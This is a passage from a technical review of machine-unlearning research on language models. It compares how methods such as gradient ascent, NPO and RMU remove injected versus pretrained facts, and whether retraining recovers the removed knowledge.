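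The contrast between the two parts depends on this choice of baseline. Suppose we instead measure the cost against the fine-tuned model and include the remaining authors in the held-out score. If the three assumptions hold around that model, the proof of Part II applies unchanged to Montenegro, because no step in it refers to pretraining. Similarly, a developer who had saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) from before the model learned about King could return to it at zero cost relative to that checkpoint. The objection would be that the model has learned a great deal since then, and the same objection applies to dropping 180 authors.

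A developer who still has θ0 and wants to remove every injected fact can use θ0 instead of an unlearning method. To keep some of the facts, the developer can build the retrained reference model from θ0. Unlearning methods are useful when retraining is too expensive or θ0 is no longer available, and Part I contains little about either case.

Part I also shows only that a solution without side effects exists, not that an unlearning method will find it. A method such as gradient ascent starts at θ0 + Δ and follows the gradients for the forget set, without access to θ0, the weights before fine-tuning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that the result of such methods depends on the order of the model's training stages, so a method that doesn't take this order into account cannot always match the retrained reference model.

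*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to the situation in Part I. It uses RESTOR, a benchmark that trains a model on false information about well-known people and other entities. None of the added information is worth keeping, so the right solution is to go back to θ0. The training lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about these entities from 64.8% to 44.3%. NPO raised it only to 48.5%, while RMU and gradient difference lowered it further, to 41.5% and 26.1%. Rezaei and colleagues' own method, which subtracts an update computed from the original weights, restored it to 64.0%, so nearly full recovery was possible even though the three standard methods did not achieve it.

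### Subtracting part of an update

Δ is a task vector, meaning a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) subtracts such vectors from the pretrained weights θ0, which moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning and weakens an ability the model already had. For one image classifier, this lowered average accuracy on the target tasks by 45.8 percentage points and changed accuracy on a control task little, whereas gradient ascent severely reduced accuracy on the control task. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) gives a theoretical reason: subtracting one task's vector hardly affects another task if the two vectors are nearly orthogonal and fine-tuning has changed the weights only a little.

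Whole tasks, such as recognising cars, may well meet this condition. TOFU is harder because the model learns about all 200 authors in the same run, and no part of Δ belongs to Montenegro alone.

Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, avoid the problem by changing how the model learns. They fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on the data about each author and combine the 200 updates in a single model. To remove one author, they reproduce that author's update by repeating the fine-tuning under identical conditions, then subtract it. This leaves exactly the model they would have built without that author.

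The drawback is that the combined model retains almost nothing about any of the authors, because the updates interfere with one another. Its average probability for the correct answers is 0.09, about the same as with no fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues raise this to 0.94 by constraining the fine-tuning and storing a mask for each author, a record of which weights to use for questions about that person. The system then has to identify whom a question is about before it answers, and 200 masks take up about six times as much storage as the model. The procedure also cannot remove pretrained facts, since nobody trained the base model in this way.

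If the invented authors were learned together, a developer can try to estimate the relevant part of the update afterwards. Rezaei and colleagues do this by fine-tuning an earlier checkpoint on the forget set and subtracting a multiple of the resulting change from the target model. They can also add back a multiple of a change computed in a similar way from a sample of the retain set. They tested the method by removing 20 of TOFU's authors from OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. For each question, GPT-4o judged whether the model's answer was closest in meaning to the correct answer, the retrained reference model's answer or one of several wrong answers. "Forgotten" below is the share of forget-set answers that were not closest to the correct answer. "Retained" is the share of answers about the other authors that were closest to either the correct answer or the reference model's.

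| Model | Forgotten | Closest to reference model on forget set | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Retrained reference model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Update estimated from θ0 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Update estimated from target model | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| NPO | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

Even with θ0 and the exact forget set, subtraction failed to remove some of the target facts and lowered the retained score from 0.94 to 0.82. RMU removed more of the target facts and kept the retained score higher, but often by refusing to answer, which the reference model would not do. Subtraction worked about as well with a checkpoint from a few hundred billion training tokens before θ0, but with a much earlier one the retained score fell to 0.64.

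Estimating the update from the target model works less well. One reason, *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (2024) suggests, is that a model that has already learned a text well may change little when trained on it again, leaving little to subtract. *NegMerge* (2024) reports that the outcome also depends heavily on how the experimenter fine-tunes the model and what multiple of the update they subtract.

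*Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) tries to split the joint update directly. For each layer, it finds the main directions in the activations on forget-set text and on retain-set text, then looks for a part of the update that acts only on the forget-set directions. In a test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 20 TOFU authors to remove, the two sets of directions overlapped by 0.87 to 0.91, where 1 is complete overlap. The edit lowered answer probabilities for the authors to forget and the authors to keep together. Injected facts about different people were therefore entangled with one another in this model, whatever their relation to pretrained knowledge.

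The edit became selective only after Tang and colleagues excluded the 1,024 strongest retain-set directions. Its forget quality was then 0.13, which is a pass, and its model utility was 0.630, compared with 0.650 for the reference model. This result comes from a single run, and Tang and colleagues used the reference model to help tune the settings. They also had to scale the edit up by a factor of 64, because the remaining directions contained little of the original update. They conclude that the edit pushes the model along directions specific to the forget set "rather than removing a finetuning delta".

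## Experiments that unlearn both kinds side by side

Four studies have run the same unlearning methods on injected and pretrained facts to look for the difference that Proposition 1 predicts. Some measure damage to other knowledge, while others measure how far or how fast the score on the target falls. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) also observes that basic unlearning methods seem to work better on fine-tuned knowledge, but it uses a separate dataset for each kind, so the datasets could explain the difference.

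### Damage to facts outside the forget set

In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried to remove everything a model knows about one person. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on all 200 TOFU authors and then removed 20 of them, each in a separate run. The five methods they tested were gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL-regularised ascent, training on refusals, and NPO combined with ordinary training on a retain set.

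After each removal, they scored the model on other invented authors and on three sets of facts from pretraining: general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, questions about real authors, and world facts. The scores below are averages over the 20 removals.

| ROUGE-L recall | Other invented authors | TriviaQA | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.984 | 0.860 | 0.933 | 0.883 |
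| Gradient ascent | 0.644 | 0.708 | 0.879 | 0.860 |
| Gradient difference | 0.816 | 0.812 | 0.907 | 0.892 |
| KL-regularised ascent | 0.443 | 0.695 | 0.779 | 0.860 |
| Training on refusals | 0.080 | 0.924 | 0.777 | 0.898 |
| NPO with retain set | 0.730 | 0.774 | 0.900 | 0.877 |

With every method, the score fell furthest on the other invented authors. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that injected knowledge is easier to damage. The drops in answer probability were less consistent. Under gradient ascent, it fell from 0.99 to 0.78 for the other invented authors, but fell further for the pretrained facts in TriviaQA, from 0.87 to 0.59.

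Ma and colleagues then compared the two kinds of target directly. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on TOFU and removed facts about 20 invented authors, one author at a time. To test facts learned in pretraining, they did the same for 20 celebrities. They used 20 questions about each person. For the celebrities, they had ChatGPT extract the questions from Wikipedia and kept only those the model already answered correctly.

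This design removes several of the differences between Carmen Montenegro and Stephen King. Both kinds of target have the same number of questions, the model starts with good recall of both, and the unlearning method works on the exact test questions in both cases. The choice of text to unlearn matters a great deal. When Ma and colleagues ran the main TOFU experiment with forget sets that the model itself had written about each author, the forget quality of NPO fell from 0.53 to 0.09.

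When the targets were celebrities, all five methods affected knowledge of other people about as much as the remaining test sets. When the targets were invented authors, gradient difference, KL-regularised ascent and training on refusals damaged knowledge of the other invented authors more than knowledge of pretrained facts. Ma and colleagues report no such gap for gradient ascent or NPO. They conclude that injected entities are "more vulnerable" than pretrained ones during unlearning.

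This finding is about collateral damage to the model's knowledge of authors it was supposed to retain. The paper doesn't compare how easily the two kinds of target can be removed. A developer could even see the result as a drawback of using injected facts, since removing one puts the others at risk.

The retain set may also explain part of the gap. It consisted of TriviaQA questions in the main experiment, and apparently in the comparison too, so methods that use it protect real-world facts but not facts about the other invented authors. All three methods that showed the gap use the retain set, and gradient ascent, which doesn't use it, showed no gap. But NPO also used it and showed no gap, so the retain set can't be the whole explanation. A fairer test would have included some invented authors in the retain set, as TOFU's own does.

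The result for training on refusals has a further problem. In the main experiment, this method cut the ROUGE score on other invented authors to 0.080 but lowered the probability of their correct answers only from 0.99 to 0.72. The model had probably learned to refuse questions in TOFU's style, and it still had much of the knowledge behind those answers.

### Damage to general abilities

The side effects in *PULSE* were much larger and occurred with the pretrained targets. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-13B on 100 invented people, then removed 50 of them in a single run, keeping the other 50 as a retain set. In another, they removed the 20 celebrities chosen as pretrained targets. Both experiments used gradient ascent, KL-regularised ascent and NPO, and measured general ability with MMBench, a standard test of skills such as recognising objects and understanding charts.

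Accuracy on the targets fell in both experiments, so the methods removed or suppressed some pretrained knowledge. But removing celebrities reduced the MMBench score by more than 90% of its original value, while removing invented people reduced it by at most about 10%. *PULSE* suggests that it is hard to remove a celebrity alone because the model learned the celebrity's relations to other people and things in pretraining.

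But a model that loses more than 90% of its score on a broad test has lost far more than knowledge related to 20 celebrities. Gradient ascent can cause this kind of breakdown with either kind of target if it runs for too long or takes steps that are too large. *PULSE* gives no learning rates or numbers of training steps for the two experiments, so readers can't check whether a lower rate or fewer steps would have prevented the breakdown.

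Its other results suggest that the outcome depends on the settings. When the researchers removed 50 invented people in five successive runs of ten, the model lost almost all of its general ability, even though removing 50 people in a single run had done little harm. Unlearning injected facts can therefore cause a similar collapse.

Which weights were updated also had a large effect. The MMBench score fell from 75.1 to 71.1 when gradient ascent updated both the language model and the projection matrix, which connects the image encoder to the language model. It fell to 48.8 when gradient ascent updated only the language model. The targets in this test were apparently invented people, since the reported accuracies are possible with 50 people and five questions of each type but not with 20 people. *PULSE* states that the experiments on invented people used LoRA for both fine-tuning and unlearning,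 but does not say whether the celebrity experiments did. If the celebrity runs updated all the weights, that could explain some of the extra damage.

### Teaching a model facts it already knows

In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) use the same facts throughout and vary the training. Their benchmark, DUET, has 28,600 question-answer pairs about real things, such as the capital of Poland. (An earlier version of the paper, *The Dual Nature of Unlearning*, calls the benchmark DUAL.) They started with 57,000 statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept those for which Llama-3.1-8B already gave an answer close in meaning to the correct one.

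They then compared the pretrained version of that model, as Meta released it, with a version fine-tuned with LoRA on all 28,600 questions. The experiment tests the effect of fine-tuning a model on what it already knows. Neither version contains invented facts, so the comparison can't show whether fiction is easier to remove than fact. Unlike the other comparisons, though, it rules out differences in content.

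Borisiuk and colleagues ranked the facts by popularity, using the number of Wikipedia pages linked to each subject and answer in Wikidata. For the main test, they took about 9,600 facts about cities and made one forget set from the most popular 5% and another from the least popular 5%, with 482 facts in each. They ran every method at the same learning rate for two passes over the forget set and tested retention on 500 other city facts. The table gives ROUGE-L scores.

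| | Pretrained: forget set | Pretrained: retain set | Fine-tuned: forget set | Fine-tuned: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Popular facts** | | | | |
| Before unlearning | 0.766 | 0.871 | 0.935 | 0.990 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.918 | 0.864 | 0.206 | 0.733 |
| Gradient difference | 0.908 | 0.884 | 0.220 | 0.760 |
| NPO | 0.922 | 0.888 | 0.364 | 0.849 |
| **Rare facts** | | | | |
| Before unlearning | 0.691 | 0.871 | 0.987 | 0.990 |
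| Gradient ascent | 0.476 | 0.717 | 0.350 | 0.931 |
| Gradient difference | 0.465 | 0.779 | 0.756 | 0.987 |
| NPO | 0.450 | 0.790 | 0.428 | 0.944 |

On popular facts, gradient ascent lowered the fine-tuned model's score from 0.935 to 0.206 but raised the pretrained model's score from 0.766 to 0.918. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the unlearning signal acts on the pretrained model like more fine-tuning on familiar material. This explanation is hard to accept, because gradient ascent reduces the probability of the correct answers.

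A second measure in the same paper suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the ROUGE score here responds to how the model words its answers. Borisiuk and colleagues had a DeepSeek language model judge whether the answers were factually accurate. By this measure, gradient ascent lowered the pretrained model's accuracy on popular facts from 0.915 to 0.804. Fine-tuning had raised the ROUGE score on these facts from 0.766 to 0.935 but lowered judged accuracy from 0.915 to 0.862. The two measures therefore disagree for popular facts in the pretrained model, although Borisiuk and colleagues say they agree across all settings.

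The next table shows how far judged accuracy fell in each case.

| Drop in judged accuracy | Pretrained: forget set | Pretrained: retain set | Fine-tuned: forget set | Fine-tuned: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Popular facts** | | | | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Gradient difference | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| NPO | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| **Rare facts** | | | | |
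| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Gradient difference | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The gap on popular facts is still large when the measure changes, with drops of about 0.6 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the pretrained one. But the fine-tuned model also lost more of its other knowledge when popular facts were removed. Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning first gives 10–50% higher retention, though at this learning rate that doesn't hold for popular facts by either measure.

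On rare facts, the advantage in forgetting nearly disappears, with judged accuracy falling by similar amounts in the two models. Under gradient difference it fell slightly less in the fine-tuned model, whose ROUGE score stayed at 0.756 while the pretrained model's fell to 0.465. The fine-tuned model lost 0.01 to 0.03 in retention, while the pretrained model lost 0.09 to 0.17. Because the two models forgot about the same amount, this is the best evidence in any of the four studies that removing facts harms retention less after fine-tuning.

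The fine-tuning data also included the 500 facts in the retain set, which weakens the comparison. The fine-tuned model had just been trained on everything it was supposed to keep, so its better retention may come from the extra training and have little to do with the targets. Ma and colleagues found the opposite with three of their methods, which damaged recently taught facts outside the forget set more than pretrained ones. One possible reason is that the model saw the DUET facts in both pretraining and fine-tuning, but TOFU's invented authors only in fine-tuning.

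On popular facts, gradient ascent lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy to 0.261, far below the pretrained model's 0.915. Unlearning therefore did more than reverse the latest round of training, which would have returned accuracy to about the pretrained level. The extra training made knowledge from pretraining easier to suppress, at least on these questions. Borisiuk and colleagues recommend such training before unlearning, but they tested the model only on the questions used for unlearning, so it may still give the facts when asked in other words.

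Unlearning did little damage to general abilities. In both versions of the model, scores on MMLU (a set of exam-style questions) and HellaSwag (a test of choosing sensible continuations) changed by no more than 3%. Targeting pretrained facts therefore does not inevitably cause the collapse seen in *PULSE*, though the pretrained model in DUET also forgot fairly little.

Borisiuk and colleagues repeated the test at the same learning rate on Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. On popular facts, two of the three methods gave the opposite result. Gradient difference lowered the pretrained model's ROUGE score from 0.698 to 0.141 but the fine-tuned model's only from 0.994 to 0.965. NPO lowered the pretrained model's score to 0.429 and the fine-tuned model's to 0.961. The fine-tuned model's judged accuracy also barely fell. On rare facts, Gemma's ROUGE scores fell much further in the fine-tuned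 version.

The reversal is probably related to the learning rate. As the rate increased, the fine-tuned Gemma model's score dropped from nearly 1 to 0 within a narrow range, so a method tested at a single rate can score near either extreme. The paper describes forgetting in fine-tuned models as smoother and easier to control, but this fits Llama better than Gemma.

Two further checks on Llama support the main pattern for popular facts. The first used 500 facts drawn from many subjects. After unlearning, the fine-tuned model scored 0.46 to 0.48 on popular facts, compared with 0.69 to 0.72 for the pretrained model. On rare facts, the fine-tuned model scored higher, at 0.65 to 0.67 compared with 0.53 to 0.60. Borisiuk and colleagues give no starting scores for this test, so the size of the drops is unknown. The second check used a method that trains the model towards adjusted versions of its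 own predictions. At the highest learning rate, this method lowered the fine-tuned model's score on popular facts from 0.935 to 0.823, while the pretrained model's score rose slightly.

The effect of a fact's popularity depends on how the model was trained. In the pretrained Llama model, popular facts were harder to remove than rare ones, which fits the expectation in TOFU that rarely mentioned people are easier to forget. After fine-tuning, popular facts were easier to remove than rare ones.

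### Speed of forgetting

Chew and colleagues compare how quickly unlearning removes the two kinds of target. Their benchmark, GEMMU, pairs real faces with 40 invented people from the CLEAR benchmark, and real landmarks with 40 invented ones such as the Scarlet Whispers Abbey. They used fine-tuning to teach the models the invented people and landmarks, since the models had learned only the real ones in pretraining. They ran NPO with identical settings on each set for eight passes over the training examples and plotted the remaining accuracy as a share of the accuracy before unlearning.

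On both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the score on invented targets dropped sharply in the first pass, while the score on real targets fell much more slowly. When Chew and colleagues averaged over eight unlearning methods, the score on invented targets still fell faster, but the gap was smaller. They attribute the smaller gap to some methods removing almost nothing and others making the model collapse.

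The plots show only the forget-set score, so they can't distinguish selective forgetting from general damage. This is a serious limitation for NPO, which came last of nine methods on both models in Chew and colleagues' ranking on real targets. On fill-in-the-blank image questions, it lowered Qwen3-VL's score from 82.6 to 22.1 for the concepts to forget and from 76.4 to 19.5 for the concepts to keep. If NPO was equally indiscriminate with invented people, the steep first drop means that NPO quickly breaks injected knowledge in general, and we can learn little from it about how cleanly one invented person can be removed.

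The plots also cover only questions with images. A model can fail these because it no longer connects a face with a name, even if it still knows facts about the named person. RMU had this effect on real targets. It cut Qwen3-VL's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with images from 88.8 to 2.5, but accuracy on the matching text-only questions fell only from 86.3 to 83.9. In *PULSE*, gradient ascent on the language model and projection matrix lowered accuracy from 78.0 to 9.6 with images and from 76.8 to 35.2 without them. Chew and colleagues taught the models invented faces from a few pictures, and face-name links learned this way may be easy to break even if the facts about the people are hard to remove.

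### Rankings of methods

If invented and real targets need different methods, a benchmark of invented people could lead developers to choose the wrong one. Chew and colleagues give the example of MANU, which removes neurons that are more important to the forget set than to the retain set. MANU had outperformed gradient difference in earlier tests on the invented people of MLLMU-Bench. Chew and colleagues rank methods on the real targets in GEMMU by the average score on what the model should keep minus the average score on what it should forget. Gradient difference ranked first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL, while MANU ranked sixth and fifth.

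The change in order is not clear evidence of a difference between invented and real targets, because GEMMU also differs from MLLMU-Bench in other ways. It tests on new examples of each concept and uses a separately chosen learning rate for each method. Chew and colleagues show that the learning rate alone can reverse a ranking. On LLaVA, RMU clearly beat KL-regularised ascent when both used a rate of 10⁻⁵, but lost by a wide margin at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

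Rankings also shift when only the model changes. KL-regularised ascent came third on LLaVA and seventh on Qwen3-VL, while SCRUB went from fourth to first. Ranking the nine methods on GEMMU's invented people and landmarks as well, with the same tuning, would have been a direct test, but the published ranking covers only the four real sets.

### Starting scores, learning rates and LoRA

The four studies compared different things under different conditions.

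| Study | Targets compared | Scores before unlearning | Unlearning settings | Use of LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 20 celebrities; 20 invented authors | Celebrity questions all answered correctly; ROUGE of 0.877 on TOFU | Same five methods for both | Not mentioned |
| *PULSE* | 20 celebrities; 50 invented people | "High accuracy" for celebrities; apparently about 77% for invented people | Same three methods; no learning rates given | Stated only for invented people |
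| Borisiuk and colleagues | 482 known facts, with and without fine-tuning on them | ROUGE of 0.69–0.77 without fine-tuning; 0.94–0.99 with it | Same learning rate for both in the main results | Used for fine-tuning |
| Chew and colleagues | Real faces and landmarks; invented ones | Rescaled so that every curve starts at 100% | Same settings for both, chosen on real targets | Used for fine-tuning and unlearning |

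Starting scores affect the size of any drop. In DUET, the fine-tuned model's ROUGE score on rare facts could fall by almost 0.3 before reaching the pretrained model's starting point. Rescaling, as in GEMMU, doesn't fully solve this, because a model that guesses on multiple-choice questions with four options still gets about 25% right. A guessing model that started at 75% keeps a third of its original score, while one that started at 100% keeps a quarter. Only Ma and colleagues filtered the pretrained questions so that the model answered all of them correctly at the start.

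The same learning rate can have a stronger effect on one model than on another. Borisiuk and colleagues measured how far the internal activations moved during unlearning of popular facts. Under gradient ascent, the average distance was 5.5 in the fine-tuned model and 3.4 in the pretrained one. Under NPO, it was 4.8 and 1.5. The fine-tuned model therefore changed more overall, and greater forgetting came with greater change. Chew and colleagues warn against comparing methods at a single shared learning rate, and the same warning applies to comparing kinds of target. They chose their own settings through a search on the real sets, and those settings may have been too aggressive for the invented ones.

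LoRA could exaggerate the gap in GEMMU because it leaves the original weights frozen. If unlearning trains the same added matrices that fine-tuning used to store the invented facts, it can change those facts directly, but it can only counteract the pretrained facts, which are stored in the frozen weights. Chew and colleagues don't say whether they merged the matrices into the main weights before unlearning. They acknowledge that training all the weights might give different results, as it did for NPO in RWKU.

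After these allowances, the same settings still seem likely to affect the two kinds of facts differently. On the Llama model in DUET and both models in GEMMU, the same procedure often lowered scores further or faster on recently taught material than on material learned only in pretraining. Rare facts in DUET are a partial exception, and popular facts in Gemma are a clear one. Settings that work on TOFU are therefore a poor guide to those a developer needs to unlearn facts about real people.

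The stronger claim, that removing pretrained facts makes the model lose more of its other knowledge, has less support. The clearest support comes from the judged accuracy on rare facts in DUET, but extra practice on the retain set may have helped the fine-tuned model there. A better test would choose the learning rate separately for each kind of target, stop both runs at the same level of forgetting, and then compare what each model has kept. None of the four studies reports this comparison.

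Even that test would not show whether pretraining itself makes the difference, because in all four studies the injected facts are also the last thing the model learned. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* reports that the loss of accuracy after unlearning on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, can vary by more than 20% depending on the order of otherwise identical training stages. An experimenter could separate the effect of recency from that of training stage by injecting facts, training the model on unrelated text, and then trying to remove the injected facts.

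## Tests of whether removed facts can be recovered

All four side-by-side studies measure forgetting by how well the model answers questions. Those scores can't show whether a method removed a fact or only hid it, but changing the questions sometimes can. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning methods and found that questions requiring a chain of several facts usually recovered more of the supposedly removed knowledge than direct questions did.

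A fact may remain in a model's weights even if no question gets the model to state it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tried four ways of recovering knowledge from an unlearned version of the open model Yi-6B, including altered prompts and storing the weights at lower precision. None worked, but further training then restored accuracy to 78.2%.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define a fact as removed when the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the fact is zero, so that even someone with full access to the weights could only guess it. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 and the model had learned that instead, successful unlearning should leave weights that do not differ in any predictable way from those left after unlearning the real date.

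### The retraining test

Nobody can calculate that quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a retraining test. They unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on some of them, and then ask about the others. Suppose an experimenter tries to remove 785 people's years of birth, then retrains the model on 628 of them. The remaining 157 can't be inferred from those 628. If the model now answers those 157 correctly, it must still have had the information after unlearning, and retraining only undid its tendency not to give such answers.

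Earlier tests often retrained the model on the same facts used to score it, and measured how quickly the score rose. Those results are hard to interpret because a model that had completely lost the facts would also relearn them, and there is no agreed speed that separates recovering facts from learning them anew.

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining. If the original model gets 60% right and the unlearned model gets 54%, the recovery rate is 54/60, or 90%.

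As with the rescaled scores in GEMMU, lucky guesses keep this ratio above zero, and they raise it more when the original model's accuracy is lower. The questions have four options, so subtracting 25 points from both accuracies corrects for guessing. The 90% in the example then becomes 29/35, or 83%.

### Historical dates and random birthdays

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with three sets of pretrained facts and one set of injected facts.

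| Forget set | Learned in | Content | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Pretraining | Dates of events in the 20th century, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Pretraining | Exam questions from five groups of subjects | Exam questions from five other groups |
| WMDP-Deduped | Pretraining | Biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, without near-duplicates | Educational web text |
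| Random Birthdays | Fine-tuning | Made-up names with random years of birth | Exam questions from MMLU |

In each case they used 628 facts for retraining and held out 157. They unlearned the facts from plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass by suppressing the facts in only one format. The three unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The last method turns each incorrect multiple-choice option into a statement and trains the model on it as if it were true.

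For their main results, they allowed accuracy on the retain set to fall by at most 5% of its original value. Without such a limit, a broken model can be mistaken for one from which the facts were successfully removed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone unlearning on WMDP. Accuracy rose by 27 percentage points in the RMU version, but very little in versions whose general behaviour had already collapsed.

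On the three pretrained sets, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Allowing more damage to other knowledge made little difference. When Deeb and Roger ran RMU on the historical dates so aggressively that retain accuracy fell to 25%, accuracy on the removed dates was still high after retraining. These results concern whether the model forgets the target facts at all, whereas Chew and colleagues' proposition assumes that it does and concerns what other knowledge it loses.

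For the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35% with both gradient difference and training on wrong answers. For comparison, Deeb and Roger also retrained a copy of the model that had never learned the birthdays. Its best accuracy on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing, probably in part because they report the best result from many runs. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate of 35% means an accuracy of about 35%, slightly above that of the model that never learned them. The margin of error is up to 5.5 points, so on this test the two methods removed nearly everything.

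After unlearning with RMU, the recovery rate was still high for the injected birthdays, as it was for the pretrained facts. Not every method can therefore remove injected facts.

The pretrained sets have no baseline equivalent to the 31.2% figure, because there is no copy of Llama 3 trained without text about Juan Carlos. A baseline is needed because retraining can raise the score even of a model that never had the facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) removes facts from numerical representations of a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). It found that its retrained reference model also regained some of the deleted facts, so it counts only the rise beyond the reference model's.

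The birthday experiment was also an easy case of removing injected facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. But their forget set contained all the injected birthdays, and their retain set contained only exam questions. Restoring the weights from before fine-tuning would therefore have been a perfect solution, unlike in TOFU.

### A mistake that reversed the result

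The first version of the paper reported the opposite result for birthdays, that retraining recovered them after unlearning. However, a few names in the set appeared more than once, each time with a different year of birth. A question from an ICLR reviewer about duplicate names led Deeb and Roger to find the mistake. They replaced the duplicates with new names, reran the experiments, and could no longer recover most of the information after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. The new result held when they repeated the fine-tuning and unlearning.

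Deeb and Roger don't explain why a few duplicates made so much difference. Most of the held-out names had no duplicate, so leaked or contradictory answers about the affected people can't account for the whole change. Perhaps the conflicting years made the model learn the set differently, but no experiment has tested this. The correction shows that results for injected facts can depend on small details of the data. Deeb and Roger have only one set of injected facts, and they recommend testing unlearning on pretrained facts because results on injected ones may overestimate how robust a method is.

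### Hiding birthdays on purpose

Low recovery could also mean that the retraining test doesn't work on random birthdays. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the birthdays were hidden. They fine-tuned only the first half of the layers until the model got 98% of the birthdays right, then froze those layers and ran gradient difference on the second half. Unlearning could not change the weights that had learned the birthdays, so the information had to still be there.

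The retain set consisted of other random birthdays, so the model had to answer correctly for some people but not for others. Unlearning succeeded only after many attempts. It lowered accuracy to 35% on the forget set and left it at 82% on the retain set. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the forget set back to 83%.

Unlearning can therefore hide injected facts without removing them, and retraining can bring them back. This makes it more likely that the low recovery in the main experiment reflects real removal. In that experiment, gradient difference could change every layer, including those that held the birthdays. However, the control is artificial, and Deeb and Roger warn that their test could miss facts that a method had hidden separately in different parts of the model, because retraining on some of them might leave the others hidden.

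### Are random facts easier to remove?

The birthdays differ from the pretrained facts in more than the stage of training. The names and years are paired at random, so the model has no general pattern to help it remember them and must memorise each one separately. Facts stored this way may be easier to erase. Retraining on some of the birthdays may also not help the model recall the others, in which case recovery would be low even if the information were still in the weights.

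Retraining recovered random birthdays in the control experiment, which is evidence against the idea that it can't recover isolated facts. The results on the other sets are evidence against another idea, that isolation makes facts easy to erase. The historical dates also look isolated from one another, since knowing when Juan Carlos became king doesn't help predict when Pac-Man came out. If isolation were the explanation, recovery should be lowest for birthdays, higher for historical dates, higher again for WMDP-Deduped and highest for the exam questions in MMLU, which draw on more shared knowledge. But recovery was similar across the three pretrained sets and differed only for the birthdays.

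This reply works well for links within each set, but less well for links to everything else the model knows. Juan Carlos became king two days after Francisco Franco died, so a model that knows when Franco died can work out when Juan Carlos became king. Retraining on other dates might encourage it to do so. The test would then count the year as a hidden fact, even though the model inferred it from knowledge that nobody tried to remove. The test requires facts that are practically impossible to guess from the rest of the training data. Random birthdays meet that requirement much better than historical dates, which pretraining texts support in many indirect ways. Some of the gap between the two kinds of fact may therefore come from related knowledge in the model rather than from how firmly the model holds the facts themselves.

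### Invented book titles that came back

Other researchers have recovered injected facts after unlearning. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned the small model Phi-1.5 on TOFU and used gradient ascent to remove facts about 10 of the invented authors. They then retrained the model on questions and answers that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked it for each author's other books.

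One of these authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning, the model gave the second title as "Tensor Law" and then began repeating phrases. After retraining on text that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, it gave *Le Petit Sultan* again.

To check whether the retraining text itself revealed the missing titles, Hu and colleagues used it to train a copy of Phi-1.5 that had not been trained on TOFU. That copy produced none of the titles. The unlearned model produced a missing title for one to four of the ten authors, depending on how long they retrained it. When they stopped unlearning earlier, the success rate was above 70%. They counted only exact titles, so "The Whispering Heart" did not count as recovering *The Whisper of Hearts*.

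These experiments show that gradient ascent can leave injected facts in a model, but they don't directly contradict the birthday result. Hu and colleagues retrained the model on text about the same authors as the missing titles, whereas Deeb and Roger retrained it on the birthdays of different people from those held out. Hu and colleagues also used LoRA to unlearn the facts, and found in a separate experiment that this made removed knowledge easier to recover. Recovery became harder as unlearning continued, so a longer run might have brought their result closer to Deeb and Roger's, though possibly by damaging the model further.

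In another test, Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel. Unlearning with gradient ascent reduced the overlap between its continuations and the original text from 0.84 to 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining it on general facts about the main characters, with no text from the excerpt, raised the overlap to 0.78. With four other unlearning methods, the overlap was at most 0.23 after unlearning and between 0.44 and 0.72 after retraining. The model had probably seen the novel in pretraining, so fine-tuning was probably not its only source for the excerpt, as it would be for facts about an invented author.

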